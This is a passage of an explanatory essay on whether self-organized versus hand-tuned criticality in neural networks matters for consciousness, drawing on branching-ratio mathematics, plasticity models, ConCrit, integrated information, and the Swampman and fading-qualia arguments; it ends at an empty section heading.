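# Self-organized and designer-tuned criticality as conditions for consciousness

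## Criticality and the two ways a network can reach it

A system is critical when it is at the boundary between two regimes. In a network of neurons, activity dies out soon after it starts in one regime and grows without limit in the other. Some theories of consciousness tie experience to this boundary, and many neuroscientists think brains stay near it by regulating themselves. An engineer can also bring an artificial network to the boundary by choosing its settings. The engineer's network and a self-regulating one may then behave alike, at least for a while, which raises the question of whether the difference between them matters for consciousness.

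"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, the subjective quality of experience. *From structure to experience* (Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Ned Block in describing it as "what it is like to be" in a given mental state, such as having a toothache or seeing red. Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which is being able to reason about the toothache or report it.

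### Avalanches and the branching ratio

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. One neuron's spike may cause other neurons to spike, and the average number of spikes that each spike causes is the branching ratio, σ. A network of neurons is subcritical when σ is below 1, critical when σ equals 1, and supercritical when σ is above 1. The same ratio describes nuclear chain reactions, as Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* explains. If each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes more than one, the reaction can run away, as in a bomb. At exactly one, the reaction continues at a steady level, as in a power plant.

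An avalanche is the whole cascade that follows from a single starting spike, with the starting spike included. Its average size depends on σ alone, and *On the robustness of scale invariance in SOC models* gives a short derivation. An avalanche of s spikes consists of one starter and s − 1 descendants. But each spike has σ descendants on average, so an avalanche of average size s̄ must also contain σs̄ descendants. Setting the two counts equal gives s̄ − 1 = σs̄, and therefore

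s̄ = 1/(1 − σ).

At σ = 0.9 the average avalanche has 10 spikes, and at σ = 0.99 it has 100. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so there is no finite average.

At criticality, every avalanche one could observe is finite, but the running average of their sizes keeps climbing the longer one watches. The probability of an avalanche of size s falls off as s^(−3/2), a power law, so an avalanche ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare. Very large avalanches are therefore rare, but big enough to keep raising the average. Below criticality, the power law holds only up to a certain size, beyond which the probability falls much more steeply. The formula in *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2023) implies that this cutoff lies near 2/(1 − σ)², which is about 200 spikes at σ = 0.9 and 20,000 at σ = 0.99.

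A finite network can't have infinitely large avalanches, so no brain is strictly critical, but brains may come close. Quanta Magazine reports that the neuroscientist Viola Priesemann and a colleague estimated σ from spikes in the cortex of rats, cats and monkeys and got 0.98 or 0.99 every time. By the formula above, those values correspond to average avalanches of 50 to 100 spikes. Power laws, the usual evidence for criticality, are weak evidence by themselves. Alain Destexhe, a theoretical neuroscientist, found them in simulated networks that were not supposed to be critical, and they remained when he replaced the neurons with randomized ones.

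Consciousness researchers became interested in criticality because its signs tend to weaken when consciousness fades. Gervais, Boucher and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework*, collected 49 studies of altered states. Most of those on deep (non-REM) sleep and nearly all of those on anaesthetized people pointed to a move away from criticality, but results from anaesthetized animals conflicted. Better evidence on sleep now comes from Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues (2026). In *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*, they analysed long recordings from the visual cortex of rats and mice and found that activity was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and furthest from it in non-REM sleep. Earlier studies had disagreed, and Sooter and colleagues suggest that some missed the difference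 because they looked only at avalanches and ignored the quiet stretches between them.

This evidence is all correlational, and criticality might accompany wakefulness without contributing anything to experience. Some researchers make a stronger claim. *The concrit framework* (2026), for example, proposes critical dynamics as a mechanism that could unify existing theories of consciousness. If criticality is important to consciousness, it is worth asking how a network reaches it.

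### Setting the dial by hand

Whether a system is critical depends on a control parameter, a quantity that determines which regime the system is in. For a piece of iron, this is temperature. Cocchi, Gollo and colleagues (2017), in *Criticality in the brain*, describe how small magnetic domains form and dissolve as the iron cools, and at one temperature merge into domains of every size up to that of the whole piece. The iron has an overall magnetic field below that temperature but not a few degrees above it.

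For a network of neurons, the natural control parameter is the average connection strength, W. A spike rarely triggers another when connections are weak, but triggers several when they are strong. A critical value, Wc, lies between these extremes. In designer tuning, someone outside the network finds Wc and sets W to it.

In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, for example, Vock and Meisel (2026) built layered networks of artificial neurons, drew the connection strengths at random, and multiplied them all by a single number, m. For these networks, whose neurons have continuous values and don't spike, they defined σ as the activity of the last layer divided by that of the first. Activity vanished within a few layers when m was 0.25 and grew from layer to layer when m was 2. A designer can make such a network critical by raising m from a low value until σ reaches 1.

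Nothing in a network that a designer has tuned to criticality keeps it there. When Vock and Meisel used the standard method to train their networks to recognize handwritten digits, the training pushed the networks into the supercritical regime. A designer could correct the setting afterward, but that correction would also come from outside the network.

### The sandpile

Physicists puzzled over the need for a tuner well before neuroscientists did. Power laws turn up in many places where nobody has adjusted anything. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld saw that ordinary critical points could not explain them, because a system reaches such a point only if a control parameter, such as temperature, has exactly the right value, and in nature that would be an accident. They proposed a model in which the critical state arises without tuning. Gunnar Pruessner, a physicist who has written a book on self-organized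 criticality, dates the field to their 1987 paper in *The Physics of Fractals*.

For example, when grains of real sand fall onto a table one at a time, they form a pile that grows steeper until further grains start to slide off. A pile that starts too steep collapses until it is just stable. Both piles end up at the same slope, where one more grain may move nothing or may set off a slide across the whole pile.

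Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld describe the computer model in full in *Self-organized criticality* (1988). It is a grid of squares, each holding a number that represents the local slope. When a square's number exceeds a threshold, the square topples. Its number drops by four and each of its four neighbours gains one, which may push a neighbour over the threshold as well. In a one-dimensional version, the pile settles with every square exactly at the threshold. On a grid that arrangement is unstable, because each toppling square affects several neighbours and the slightest nudge spreads everywhere. The pile therefore relaxes a little further, until enough squares are safely below the threshold that a disturbance does not always cross the whole grid. Avalanches then occur in all sizes.

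Bak and colleagues used "self-organized" to mean that the system evolves to the critical state without its starting conditions having to be specified in detail. In other words, the critical state is an attractor. The slope plays the same role as temperature in iron, but the avalanches themselves lower it when added grains have raised it.

Bak later proposed that brains work this way too. But a grain of sand that leaves one square arrives at another, so the amount of sand stays the same except at the edges. Zeraati, Priesemann and Levina (2020), in *Self-organization toward criticality by synaptic plasticity*, point out that spikes are not conserved in this way. A neuron can receive ten spikes and send none, or receive one and pass it to thousands of cells. Whether activity sustains itself depends on the strengths of the connections, which change constantly. So if a brain stays near criticality,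 something must be adjusting its connections or the excitability of its neurons.

### A rule that holds a network near criticality

Known biological processes could do the adjusting. In homeostatic plasticity, a neuron that has been firing less than usual strengthens its incoming connections or becomes more excitable, and one that has been firing more than usual does the reverse. This takes hours or days, according to Zeraati and colleagues. Other processes are faster. For example, each spike uses up some of the chemical transmitter at a synapse (the junction between two neurons), which weakens the connection until the supply recovers.

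Kinouchi, Pazzini and Copelli (2020), in *Mechanisms of self-organized quasicriticality in neuronal networks models*, review many mathematical versions of such processes. The simplest one works in discrete time steps, which one can think of as milliseconds. At every step, each synapse gains a small amount 1/τ. Whenever the neuron on its sending side fires, the synapse also loses an amount u. Averaged over the network, this gives

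W[t+1] = W[t] + 1/τ − uρ[t],

where ρ[t] is the fraction of neurons firing at step t. W stops changing when the gain equals the loss, that is, when 1/τ = uρ. The fixed point is therefore

ρ* = 1/(τu).

If τ = 1000 and u = 0.1, then τu = 100 and ρ* = 0.01, so the rule is in balance when 1% of the neurons are firing. The connections strengthen when activity is below that level and weaken when it is above. If the network falls silent, W rises by 0.001 per step. If 5% of the neurons are firing, W gains 0.001 and loses 0.005, a net fall of 0.004 per step.

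So far this says only that the rule holds the firing rate at 1%. The connection to criticality comes from a second relation. Below Wc the activity dies out and ρ is zero. Just above it, activity can sustain itself at a low level, which Kinouchi and colleagues write as

ρ ≈ C × ((W − Wc)/Wc)^β.

The exponent β and the prefactor C depend on the kind of network. In a mean-field model, where every neuron responds to the average activity of all the others, β is typically 1. If C is also 1, ρ equals the fraction by which W exceeds its critical value, so a firing level of 0.01 means W is about 1% above critical.

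A small example shows why activity settles down even when W is above critical. Suppose Wc = 1 and a neuron must sit out the step after it fires. When a fraction ρ of the neurons is sitting out, a spike causes on average only W(1 − ρ) further spikes, and activity levels off when this product equals 1. For W = 1.01, that happens at ρ ≈ 0.0099, almost exactly the 1% above.

The rule contains neither Wc nor σ. No part of the network measures how far it is from criticality, and each synapse depends only on the firing of one neuron. The network ends up near the critical point because that is the only place where it can keep firing steadily at such a low rate. A larger product τu brings it closer: with τu = 1000, W would be about 0.1% above critical, and with τu = 10 it would be about 10% above. (The constants τ and u are hyperparameters, constants of the regulating rule itself, and somebody still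 has to choose them.)

In a network with a finite number of neurons, chance fluctuations keep knocking W away from the fixed point, so it climbs slowly, drops, and climbs again. Kinouchi and colleagues call this hovering self-organized quasicriticality. The model also puts the network slightly above the critical point, whereas Priesemann's estimates put living cortex slightly below it, so the model is at best a simplified picture of what a brain does. The more general idea that brains regulate towards criticality has broader support. *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* proposes that the brain's many stabilizing processes have criticality as their common target, and backs the proposal with a meta-analysis of 143 datasets.

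A similar rule also works in artificial networks. In the second half of their experiment, Vock and Meisel stopped relying on m and applied a simple rule to each neuron instead. The rule weakens some of a neuron's incoming connections if its response varies across inputs more than the inputs themselves do, and strengthens them otherwise. Networks that started anywhere from m = 0.25 to m = 2 all moved to σ = 1, so the same network design can reach criticality by either route.

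### Two networks with the same activity

To see whether the difference matters, imagine two spiking networks with the same neurons and wiring. In both, an occasional stray input restarts the activity whenever it dies out. In the self-regulating network, the rule above has brought W to about 1.01 and is still running. In the hand-set network, an engineer has copied every connection strength from the self-regulating network at one moment and fixed it there. The two networks now have the same activity.

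How long the two networks keep the same connection strengths depends on the speed of the rule. With u = 0.1, a single spike weakens a neuron's outgoing synapses by about a tenth, and the strengths in the two networks soon differ. Zeraati and colleagues regard such fast plasticity as an inseparable part of a network's dynamics, and expect that switching it off will almost always destroy the apparent criticality. If the plasticity is slow, someone can switch it off after it has made the network critical, and the network stays critical. The fixed point depends only on the product τu, so setting τ to 1,000,000 and u to 0.0001 keeps the product at 100 while making the rule a thousand times slower. The average connection strength then changes by only a fraction of 1% in a second, and a researcher who recorded spikes for a few seconds would have no practical way to tell which network was which.

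Suppose someone weakens every connection in both networks by 5%, so that W falls from 1.01 to about 0.96. The hand-set network becomes subcritical and stays that way, with avalanches averaging about 25 spikes. In the self-regulating network, W climbs by up to a millionth per step and is back near the critical point after some 50,000 steps, a little under a minute if a step is a millisecond. The networks had always differed in how they would respond to a disturbance, but their spikes did not show this before the disturbance.

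### Three claims about self-organization

Someone who says that self-organization matters for consciousness could be making any of three claims about this pair.

According to the origin claim, it matters how a system became critical, and the hand-set network lacks something because an engineer tuned it to criticality. The clearest test is to switch off the slow rule in the self-regulating network. Its connections are then fixed, so it is physically just like the hand-set network and differs only in its history. A defender of the origin claim has to say that this history still makes a difference to experience now.

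The mechanism claim is about whether the system now has a regulating rule that holds it near criticality. A network would stop qualifying if its rule were switched off, whatever its history. An engineer could also make the hand-set network qualify by adding the rule, even though a person had set its starting point.

The stakes claim holds that regulation matters only if the system's own continued existence depends on it. Neither network in the pair meets this condition. If the self-regulating network's rule failed and its activity stopped for good, its neurons and connections would remain intact. By contrast, an animal would die if its brain fell silent or went into a seizure that never ended.

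| System | Became critical through its own dynamics | Contains a working regulator now | Its existence depends on the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set network | No | No | No |
| Self-regulating network, rule switched off | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-set network, rule added later | No | Yes | No |
| Self-regulating network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living brain, if it regulates itself to criticality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

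Someone can reject all three claims and still think criticality is essential for consciousness, if they believe that only a network's present activity matters. Someone can also agree that regulators are useful because they make a network robust, but deny that regulators have anything to do with experience.

The bottom row of the table shows why the findings on sleep and anaesthesia can't settle the matter by themselves. A sleeping rat has the same history and homeostatic machinery as it had when awake, and its life still depends on its brain. Sooter and colleagues saw a change in the activity's distance from criticality between waking and deep sleep, and someone could count that change as relevant whether they accept one of the three claims or none of them.

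## The view that only the present dynamics matter

The simplest view is that the pasts of the hand-set and self-regulating networks are irrelevant to whether they are conscious. If both are equally close to the critical point and their activity is alike, either both have experiences or neither does. Theories that link criticality to consciousness tend to fit this view because they are about what a network does now, but the arguments for it come from philosophers who have thought about exact duplicates.

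### ConCrit and its two hypotheses

*The concrit framework*, by Inbal Algom and Oren Shriki, starts from two effects of approaching a critical point: a network's internal representations become richer, and the network becomes more sensitive to its own state. Algom and Shriki infer that a system capable of experience is more likely to be conscious near criticality and more likely to lose consciousness as it moves away.

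In a later paper, Algom and colleagues state this idea in a weak and a strong form. The weak hypothesis is that being closer to criticality makes conscious experience more likely or more intense. The strong hypothesis is that criticality is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so any significant change in conscious state must come with a measurable change in distance from criticality.

Both hypotheses are about distance from the critical point, and neither specifies how the system got there. A value of W set by an engineer counts the same as one produced by a plasticity rule. Shriki's abstract for a seminar on *The concrit framework* mentions model networks that evolve toward criticality by themselves. Such models help to explain why brains might be critical, but they don't make self-organization a condition of consciousness.

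Without a restriction, the strong hypothesis would make Bak's sandpile conscious, since the sandpile is critical. Algom and colleagues limit their framework to biological systems, such as the human brain, in which researchers can assess consciousness independently through behaviour and clinical signs. They also deny that criticality is the only possible route to experience. This is hard to reconcile with calling criticality "necessary", unless the strong hypothesis also applies only to those biological systems.

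They leave open whether an artificial network with critical dynamics could have even minimal experience, because they think consciousness also depends on the substrate, the material that carries the dynamics. So they need not accept that a hand-set silicon network is as conscious as a brain. But their reason would be the network's material, which is a fact about the present, and the same reason would apply to a silicon network that regulated itself.

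### Susceptibility and autonomy

Algom and colleagues base their account on Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and body are one thing described in two ways. In their view, near-critical brain activity is the same event as the experience, described physically, rather than its cause. They match three properties of brain activity, all of which they think peak near criticality, with three aspects of the mind.

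Entropy, which measures the variety of activity patterns a brain can produce, corresponds to the richness of experience. A network that produces eight patterns equally often has an entropy of 3 bits. If it instead produces one pattern 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, its entropy is only about 0.6 bits. Scale-free dynamics, in which small and large stretches of activity have the same structure, correspond to what they call structural adequacy. Spinoza thought the mind grasps most adequately the properties equally present in the parts and the whole, and they see a physical counterpart in scale-free activity. The third property, internal susceptibility, is a system's sensitivity to its own earlier states and corresponds to the mind's capacity to monitor itself.

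A network can have internal susceptibility even if its most important setting was chosen by hand. Internal susceptibility requires only that activity feed back on later activity, not that it also adjust the connection strengths, as it does in a plasticity rule. Algom and colleagues identify this property with the relevant kind of autonomy, although they attribute autonomy to self-regulating systems that generate their own control. They connect autonomy with Spinoza's claim that a mind understands more distinctly the more its body's actions depend on that body alone.

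The average size of an avalanche is a simple measure of how strongly a network's activity depends on its own earlier activity, and the branching ratio σ alone determines that size. If an engineer sets a network to σ = 0.99, its activity therefore depends on its earlier activity as strongly as it would in a network that regulated itself to that value.

Algom and colleagues separate structural adequacy from Spinoza's full adequacy, which requires that an idea arise from the mind's own activity. Structural adequacy depends on an idea's organization and not on its causal history, so an idea with an external cause can still be structurally adequate. This distinction concerns the origin of an idea, and a network can have ideas of either origin however it became critical, so the distinction does not settle how to judge hand-set networks.

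Newer measures of consciousness also leave out a system's history. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) fits a recurrent network model to recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of monkeys that were awake, anaesthetized or recovering. It then calculates the model's response function, which describes how much the activity changes after a small disturbance. The size of the response tracked the animals' conscious state, and earlier theoretical work by the same team had shown that it peaks near the transition between order and chaos.

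Researchers can calculate this measure without knowing how the brain reached its present state, but the brain's history could still matter to consciousness. A fuel gauge is a good guide to whether a car will keep going only because every car has an engine. Similarly, a measure could track consciousness in monkeys while omitting a requirement that all monkey brains meet.

### Integrated information at a chosen temperature

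*The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality* (Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the researchers set the control parameter themselves. They were testing a link between criticality and integrated information theory, which holds that the quantity of a conscious experience is Φ (phi), a measure of how much a system's causal structure exceeds the sum of its parts.

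They used the Ising model, which physicists first developed to describe magnets. Each node of the network is in state +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when strongly connected nodes agree:

H = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where sᵢ is the state of node i and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j. A node always flips if that would lower the energy or leave it unchanged. If a flip would raise the energy by ΔE, it happens with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. For example, a flip that costs 2 units of energy happens about twice in a billion tries at T = 0.1, a third of the time at T = 1.8, and 61% of the time at T = 4. Low temperatures therefore lock the nodes into agreement, while high temperatures make them nearly random.

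Popiel and colleagues generated 159 five-node networks with random positive connections between all the nodes. They kept the networks small because the time it takes to compute Φ increases extremely fast with the number of nodes. They ran every network at 200 temperatures between 0.1 and 4, letting it settle for 500 steps and then measuring it for 2,000. The connections stayed fixed, and nothing in the networks could affect the temperature, so this was designer tuning.

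The fluctuation of Φ over time peaked at T = 1.8, as did the model's magnetic susceptibility, whose peak is the usual sign of a critical point. Φ itself could also be high at lower temperatures, where it hardly varied. Popiel and colleagues argue that criticality gives the "best" conscious experience because Φ is both large and variable only at the critical point. But integrated information theory equates the quantity of consciousness with Φ, not with its fluctuations, so under the theory a network well below the critical temperature could be just as conscious.

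The study is more useful for judging whether a network's origins matter. Calculating Φ requires only the network's current state and a table of how likely each node is to be +1 or −1 next, given each of the 32 possible states of the five-node network. It doesn't require the network's past. Popiel and colleagues end by suggesting that consciousness may arise from the brain's tendency to organize itself toward criticality, and they leave networks that change over time to future work. In their simulations, however, the peak appeared without any self-organization. These results give no reason to think that self-organization affects Φ except by bringing a network to the right temperature.

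### The duplicate argument

A theory that ignores history might simply be incomplete. The argument that history really is irrelevant goes as follows:

1. Take a network that has brought itself to criticality, and switch off its rule so that its connections stay fixed.
2. Build a second network from the same kinds of parts. Set every connection to the same strength and put every neuron in the same state.
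3. The two networks are now physically identical. Given the same inputs and the same chance events, they will do the same things from now on.
4. What a system experiences depends on its present physical state and activity.
5. The two networks therefore have the same experiences, if they have any, although only one of them organized itself.

Someone who accepts the origin claim has to reject step 4. A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson shows how much this would involve. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to go on writing philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

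Suppose Davidson had a toothache when Swampman appeared. Swampman has an identical inflamed tooth, the same signals reach the same parts of his brain, and he holds his jaw and groans. It is hard to believe that he feels nothing just because his body is only a few seconds old.

Intuitions about such strange cases may be unreliable, but Chalmers (1995) supports this one with an argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. A functional organization consists of a set of components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and inputs. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of a waking one.

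Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same jobs. If the all-silicon brain at the end has no experience, then experience must have vanished suddenly or faded along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron made the difference between rich experience and none. If it faded, then someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees faint pink at a basketball game while sincerely insisting that the uniforms are bright red. Joe is attentive and rational, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that experience stays the same throughout.

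The philosopher John Searle took the possibility of such fading seriously and suggested that the patient might notice the loss but be unable to report it. The patient would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that this brain could not form the new belief that it is going blind, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

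Chalmers's argument about materials also works for a brain's history. In this version, an engineer takes a brain whose connections reached their strengths through its own plasticity, and replaces them one at a time with exact copies whose strengths the engineer has set. If a self-organized origin were necessary for experience, the person's experience would have to vanish or fade during the replacement, even though the person would keep making the same judgements about it. This would be even odder than in the silicon case, because the new parts are physically just like the old ones.

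Chalmers also has an argument that could be used against the idea that the hand-set brain would have experiences of a different kind. He imagines installing a backup circuit in someone's brain, with a switch between it and the original. If the circuits gave rise to different experiences, flipping the switch could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. The person would never notice, because both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way. The same thought experiment would apply to a self-organized circuit and its hand-set copy.

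Chalmers offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) shows how one could resist the gradual-replacement argument, known as fading qualia, by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular holistic structure. Mogensen notes that Chalmers now regards this argument as the stronger of his two.

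Mogensen's reply weakens the case for conscious silicon brains but gives little support to the origin claim. Someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious can point to a physical difference between chips and neurons, but the self-organized network and its copy are physically identical. Accepting that exact physical duplicates have the same experiences is enough to reject the origin claim. This assumption is weaker than functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of. Algom and colleagues could accept the weaker assumption and still hold that substrate matters.

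### The reply from theories of mental content

Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. It can't recognize Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and it can't mean "house" by the sound "house", because it never learned the word. If a duplicate can lack thoughts because of its past, perhaps it can lack experience for the same reason.

In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan, who had described a similar accidental double in 1984, gives two arguments that history matters. One is that human brains have the function of thinking because of their evolutionary history, which Swampman's brain lacks. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so his supposed thoughts can't be true or false, and Millikan concludes that he doesn't think.

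Millikan's other argument is that Swampman's dispositions can't determine whom his thoughts refer to. He might be disposed to respond to Davidson's wife, but he might also be disposed to respond in the same way to her sister, or to a lookalike in Australia whom he will never meet. Something has to determine which of these responses would be mistakes, and Millikan argues that only history can.

Neither argument is about felt experience, so extending them to consciousness requires a further premise, which Fred Dretske supplies. In *Experience as Representation*, he argues that what an experience is like depends entirely on the properties it represents things as having. When someone sees an orange pumpkin, nothing in the person's head is orange, just as a book can tell a story about a pumpkin without containing one. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske holds more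 generally that every fact about the mind is a fact about what something represents, which in turn depends on what information it has the function of providing.

Dretske also thinks that any plausible theory of representation makes what a system represents depend on its relations to the outside world, possibly including past ones. It follows that two biologically identical organisms with different histories could have different experiences. Dretske acknowledges that this is hard to accept. Many philosophers agree that two biological twins can have different beliefs about the liquids in front of them if one liquid is water and the other is a lookalike, but fewer agree that the liquids could look different to them.

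But a philosopher can accept a historical theory of content without accepting Dretske's further premise, and so can hold that Swampman's toothache hurts even if his thoughts are about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* allows that, on theories that derive mental content from a history of evolution and learning, Swampman may have no mental states "except perhaps phenomenal states".

Even if Dretske is right about experience, the origin claim doesn't follow, because it is about a different part of a system's history. Dretske's view requires a history that gives brain states the job of representing such things as colour and movement, while the origin claim requires that W moved to Wc without outside help. If a surgeon restored an adult's brain to criticality by adjusting the overall strength of its connections, its visual states could keep the functions they had acquired through evolution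 and learning. Conversely, a self-regulating network in a sealed box might reach Wc on its own without representing anything.

Davidson's view supports the origin claim even less. In a footnote, he says he is not denying that an artificial or accidental creature could think. Swampman just needs time to build up a history of dealings with the world, and a hand-set network could build one up too.

Millikan would still object to drawing lessons from such cases. Humans resemble one another because they share an ancestry, but Swampman resembles them by accident, so he doesn't belong to the kind that human psychology studies. *What really lives in the swamp* accepts that Swampman therefore can't be a counterexample to historical theories, but argues that he can still show which features an explanation depends on. One imagines removing a feature and checks whether the explanation still works, as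 one might show that a can opener's colour doesn't affect how it opens cans. The same method applies to a self-organized network and its copy. Any explanation of avalanche sizes in terms of σ works for both, as does any explanation of experience that relies only on distance from criticality. These duplicates are also much less fantastical than Swampman, since engineers routinely copy the connection strengths of artificial networks.

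### Networks that are not duplicates

The duplicate argument defeats the origin claim unless someone can explain why a past that left no physical trace should affect experience now. It does not defeat the mechanism claim, because the hand-set network is not a duplicate of the self-regulating network while the latter's rule is still running, even when their spikes are identical.

These networks have different functional organizations by Chalmers's definition, because firing changes the connection strengths in only one of them. He also requires a description detailed enough to capture how a system is disposed to behave, and only the self-regulating network is disposed to recover if someone weakens its connections. His principle applies only to systems with the same organization, so it leaves open whether these two would have the same experiences.

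The meaning of "only the present dynamics matter" also becomes unclear. If the dynamics include every rule by which the network's state changes, then a working regulator is part of them. If they include only the spikes that actually occur, the view no longer fits ConCrit, since entropy and susceptibility also depend on what the network could do. To exclude regulators and still fit ConCrit, the view has to count the neurons' fast responses but not the slow drift of W.

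A variation on Chalmers's switch supports this position. Suppose a slow rule keeps a conscious person's brain near criticality by adjusting its connection strengths, and someone turns the rule off for one second. The rule would have changed the strengths very little in that time, so the person's perceptions, judgements and reports would continue almost exactly as before. If experience required the rule to be working at every moment, the person's experience would stop for that second, even though they were paying full attention and still judged that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this kind of split between experience and judgement very implausible.

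This argument doesn't apply to fast plasticity. Turning off a fast rule changes the network's activity almost at once, so the rule is part of the present dynamics. The disagreement is about slow regulators. Someone who thinks they are necessary for experience could say they matter only over longer periods, or accept that experience might stop without the person noticing. Otherwise, they have to explain what a slow regulator contributes to experience during a second in which it barely affects the neurons' activity.

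## The view that a working regulator is part of the condition

According to the mechanism claim, a critical network also needs a working regulator that holds it near criticality in order to be conscious. Several accounts of consciousness have "self-organized criticality" in their titles or main theses, so they seem to support this claim. One can test this by deleting "self-organized" from each account and seeing what changes.

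In *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, Walter and Hinterberger (2022) review 71 publications and define self-organized criticality as behaviour that a system shows when it goes through a phase transition. Their example is boiling water, which turns to vapour at a particular temperature. But water doesn't set its own temperature, so the example leaves out what Bak and colleagues meant by "self-organized".

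The models that Walter and Hinterberger discuss also leave out the regulator. Kim and Lee simulated the brain as a network of coupled oscillators and varied the strength of the coupling themselves. Φ was highest where the network was most susceptible to disturbance. Enzo Tagliazucchi gave the regions of a simulated brain a threshold for passing on activity and found that Φ peaked at the critical threshold. As in the study by Popiel and colleagues, which Walter and Hinterberger's review also covers, designer tuning was enough to produce these results. The review lists the choice of a biologically plausible control parameter among the field's unsolved problems. A theory in which self-organization mattered would have to name that parameter, because the regulator acts on it.

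### The body as regulator

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Self-organized criticality enables conscious integration through brain-body resonance*, proposes that signals passing between brain and body keep the brain near criticality, and that without them the brain would become subcritical and lose its capacity for conscious integration. The regulator is essential to this theory, but the evidence for it is weak.

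The data are scalp-electrode recordings from ten people counting flashes on a screen, with 500 trials in all. Gamal Eldin compared the raw recordings with versions from which software had removed two or three eye-movement components per person, which researchers normally discard as noise. In the raw recordings, synchrony across the electrodes accounted for about 19% of the variation in the size of the brain's response to a flash, compared with about 2% once the eye-movement components were removed. Removing the same number of other large components made little difference.

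But this procedure only removed signals from the recordings. The participants' brains and bodies were connected the whole time, so the comparison can't show what a brain would do without its body. Eye movements offer a simpler explanation. They produce voltages that reach many scalp electrodes at once, which could make both the synchrony and the response look larger without regulating anything. Even the analysis of influences between "brain" and "body" compared electrodes at the back of the head with electrodes at the front.

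The evidence for criticality is no stronger. Gamal Eldin found 37,188 avalanches in the raw recordings, but fitted the power law to only the 126 largest. An exponential curve, which is not a sign of criticality, fitted those 126 about as well. In the cleaned recordings, every alternative fitted better than a power law. Gamal Eldin takes this contrast as evidence that the body keeps the brain near criticality, but a few large eye movements could also have produced the biggest avalanches.

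Gamal Eldin suggests that deterministic digital machines may face fundamental limits if conscious integration requires a body, random disturbances, resonance and thermodynamic costs. Analogue hardware with a body might do better. Gamal Eldin describes these predictions as untested, and the study involved neither kind of machine.

### Feelings as regulators

Tucker, Luu and Friston (2025), in *The Criticality of Consciousness*, hold that waking consciousness requires self-organized criticality and that feelings regulate it. They start from active inference, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. One control system, which people experience as elation, increases the weight (E) given to existing expectations. Another, which people experience as anxiety, increases the weight (I) given to sensory evidence.

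For example, suppose someone expects a walk to take 10 minutes, a map suggests 20, and the two sources are equally reliable to begin with. The best estimate is then

(10E + 20I)/(E + I).

This comes to 15 minutes when E and I are equal, and to 17.5 minutes when I is three times E.

Tucker and colleagues associate criticality with a balance between the two weights. The brain adjusts both weights itself to minimize variational free energy, which is complexity (how far its beliefs have moved from its earlier expectations) minus accuracy (how well its beliefs predict the evidence). During the day, opportunities shift the balance towards elation and threats shift it towards anxiety. At night, the brain is subcritical in non-REM sleep and supercritical in REM sleep, and alternating between them restores the balance by morning.

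Deleting "self-organized" would therefore change this theory a great deal. An engineer who fixed E and I at equal values would keep the balance but remove the rises and falls that people experience as elation and anxiety. The nightly resetting, by contrast, prepares the brain for consciousness while the person is, on this account, unconscious. If a drug restored exactly the same balance, the theory would give no reason to think that the next day's experience lacked anything.

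The theory draws on anatomy, sleep research and mathematical models, and much of it is untested. It also uses "criticality" to mean something other than a branching ratio of 1. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the balance between expectation and evidence has properties like those of a critical network, but E could equal I in a network whose activity was dying out. Treating REM sleep as unconscious because it is supercritical is also contentious, since people woken from it often report vivid dreams.

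### What a regulator adds

In the simpler case of the two spiking networks, a regulator adds the ability to recover from a disturbance. Recovery from a 5% cut took almost a minute with the slow rule, but setting τ = 1000 and u = 0.1 makes it much quicker. If both networks start at the critical value, W = 1, weakening every connection by 10% lowers W to 0.9 in both.

The hand-set network stays at 0.9, so each stray input continues to set off an avalanche of 10 spikes on average. The regulated network is also nearly silent at first, so its connections lose almost nothing through firing and gain 0.001 per step. After 50 steps W is about 0.95, where avalanches average 20 spikes. After 90 steps it is about 0.99, where they average 100. The network is back at the critical point after about 100 steps, or a tenth of a second if each step is a millisecond.

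This is a real difference in what the two networks can do, but someone who thinks that only present dynamics matter can easily explain it. Both networks move away from criticality when their connections weaken, and only the regulated one returns. If criticality supports experience, the regulator helps experience to continue, much as a thermostat helps a room stay warm, but this doesn't show that it adds anything to experience while both networks are critical. The mechanism claim requires the two networks to differ in a way that matters to experience even before anyone changes their connections.

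### Counting the regulator as causal structure

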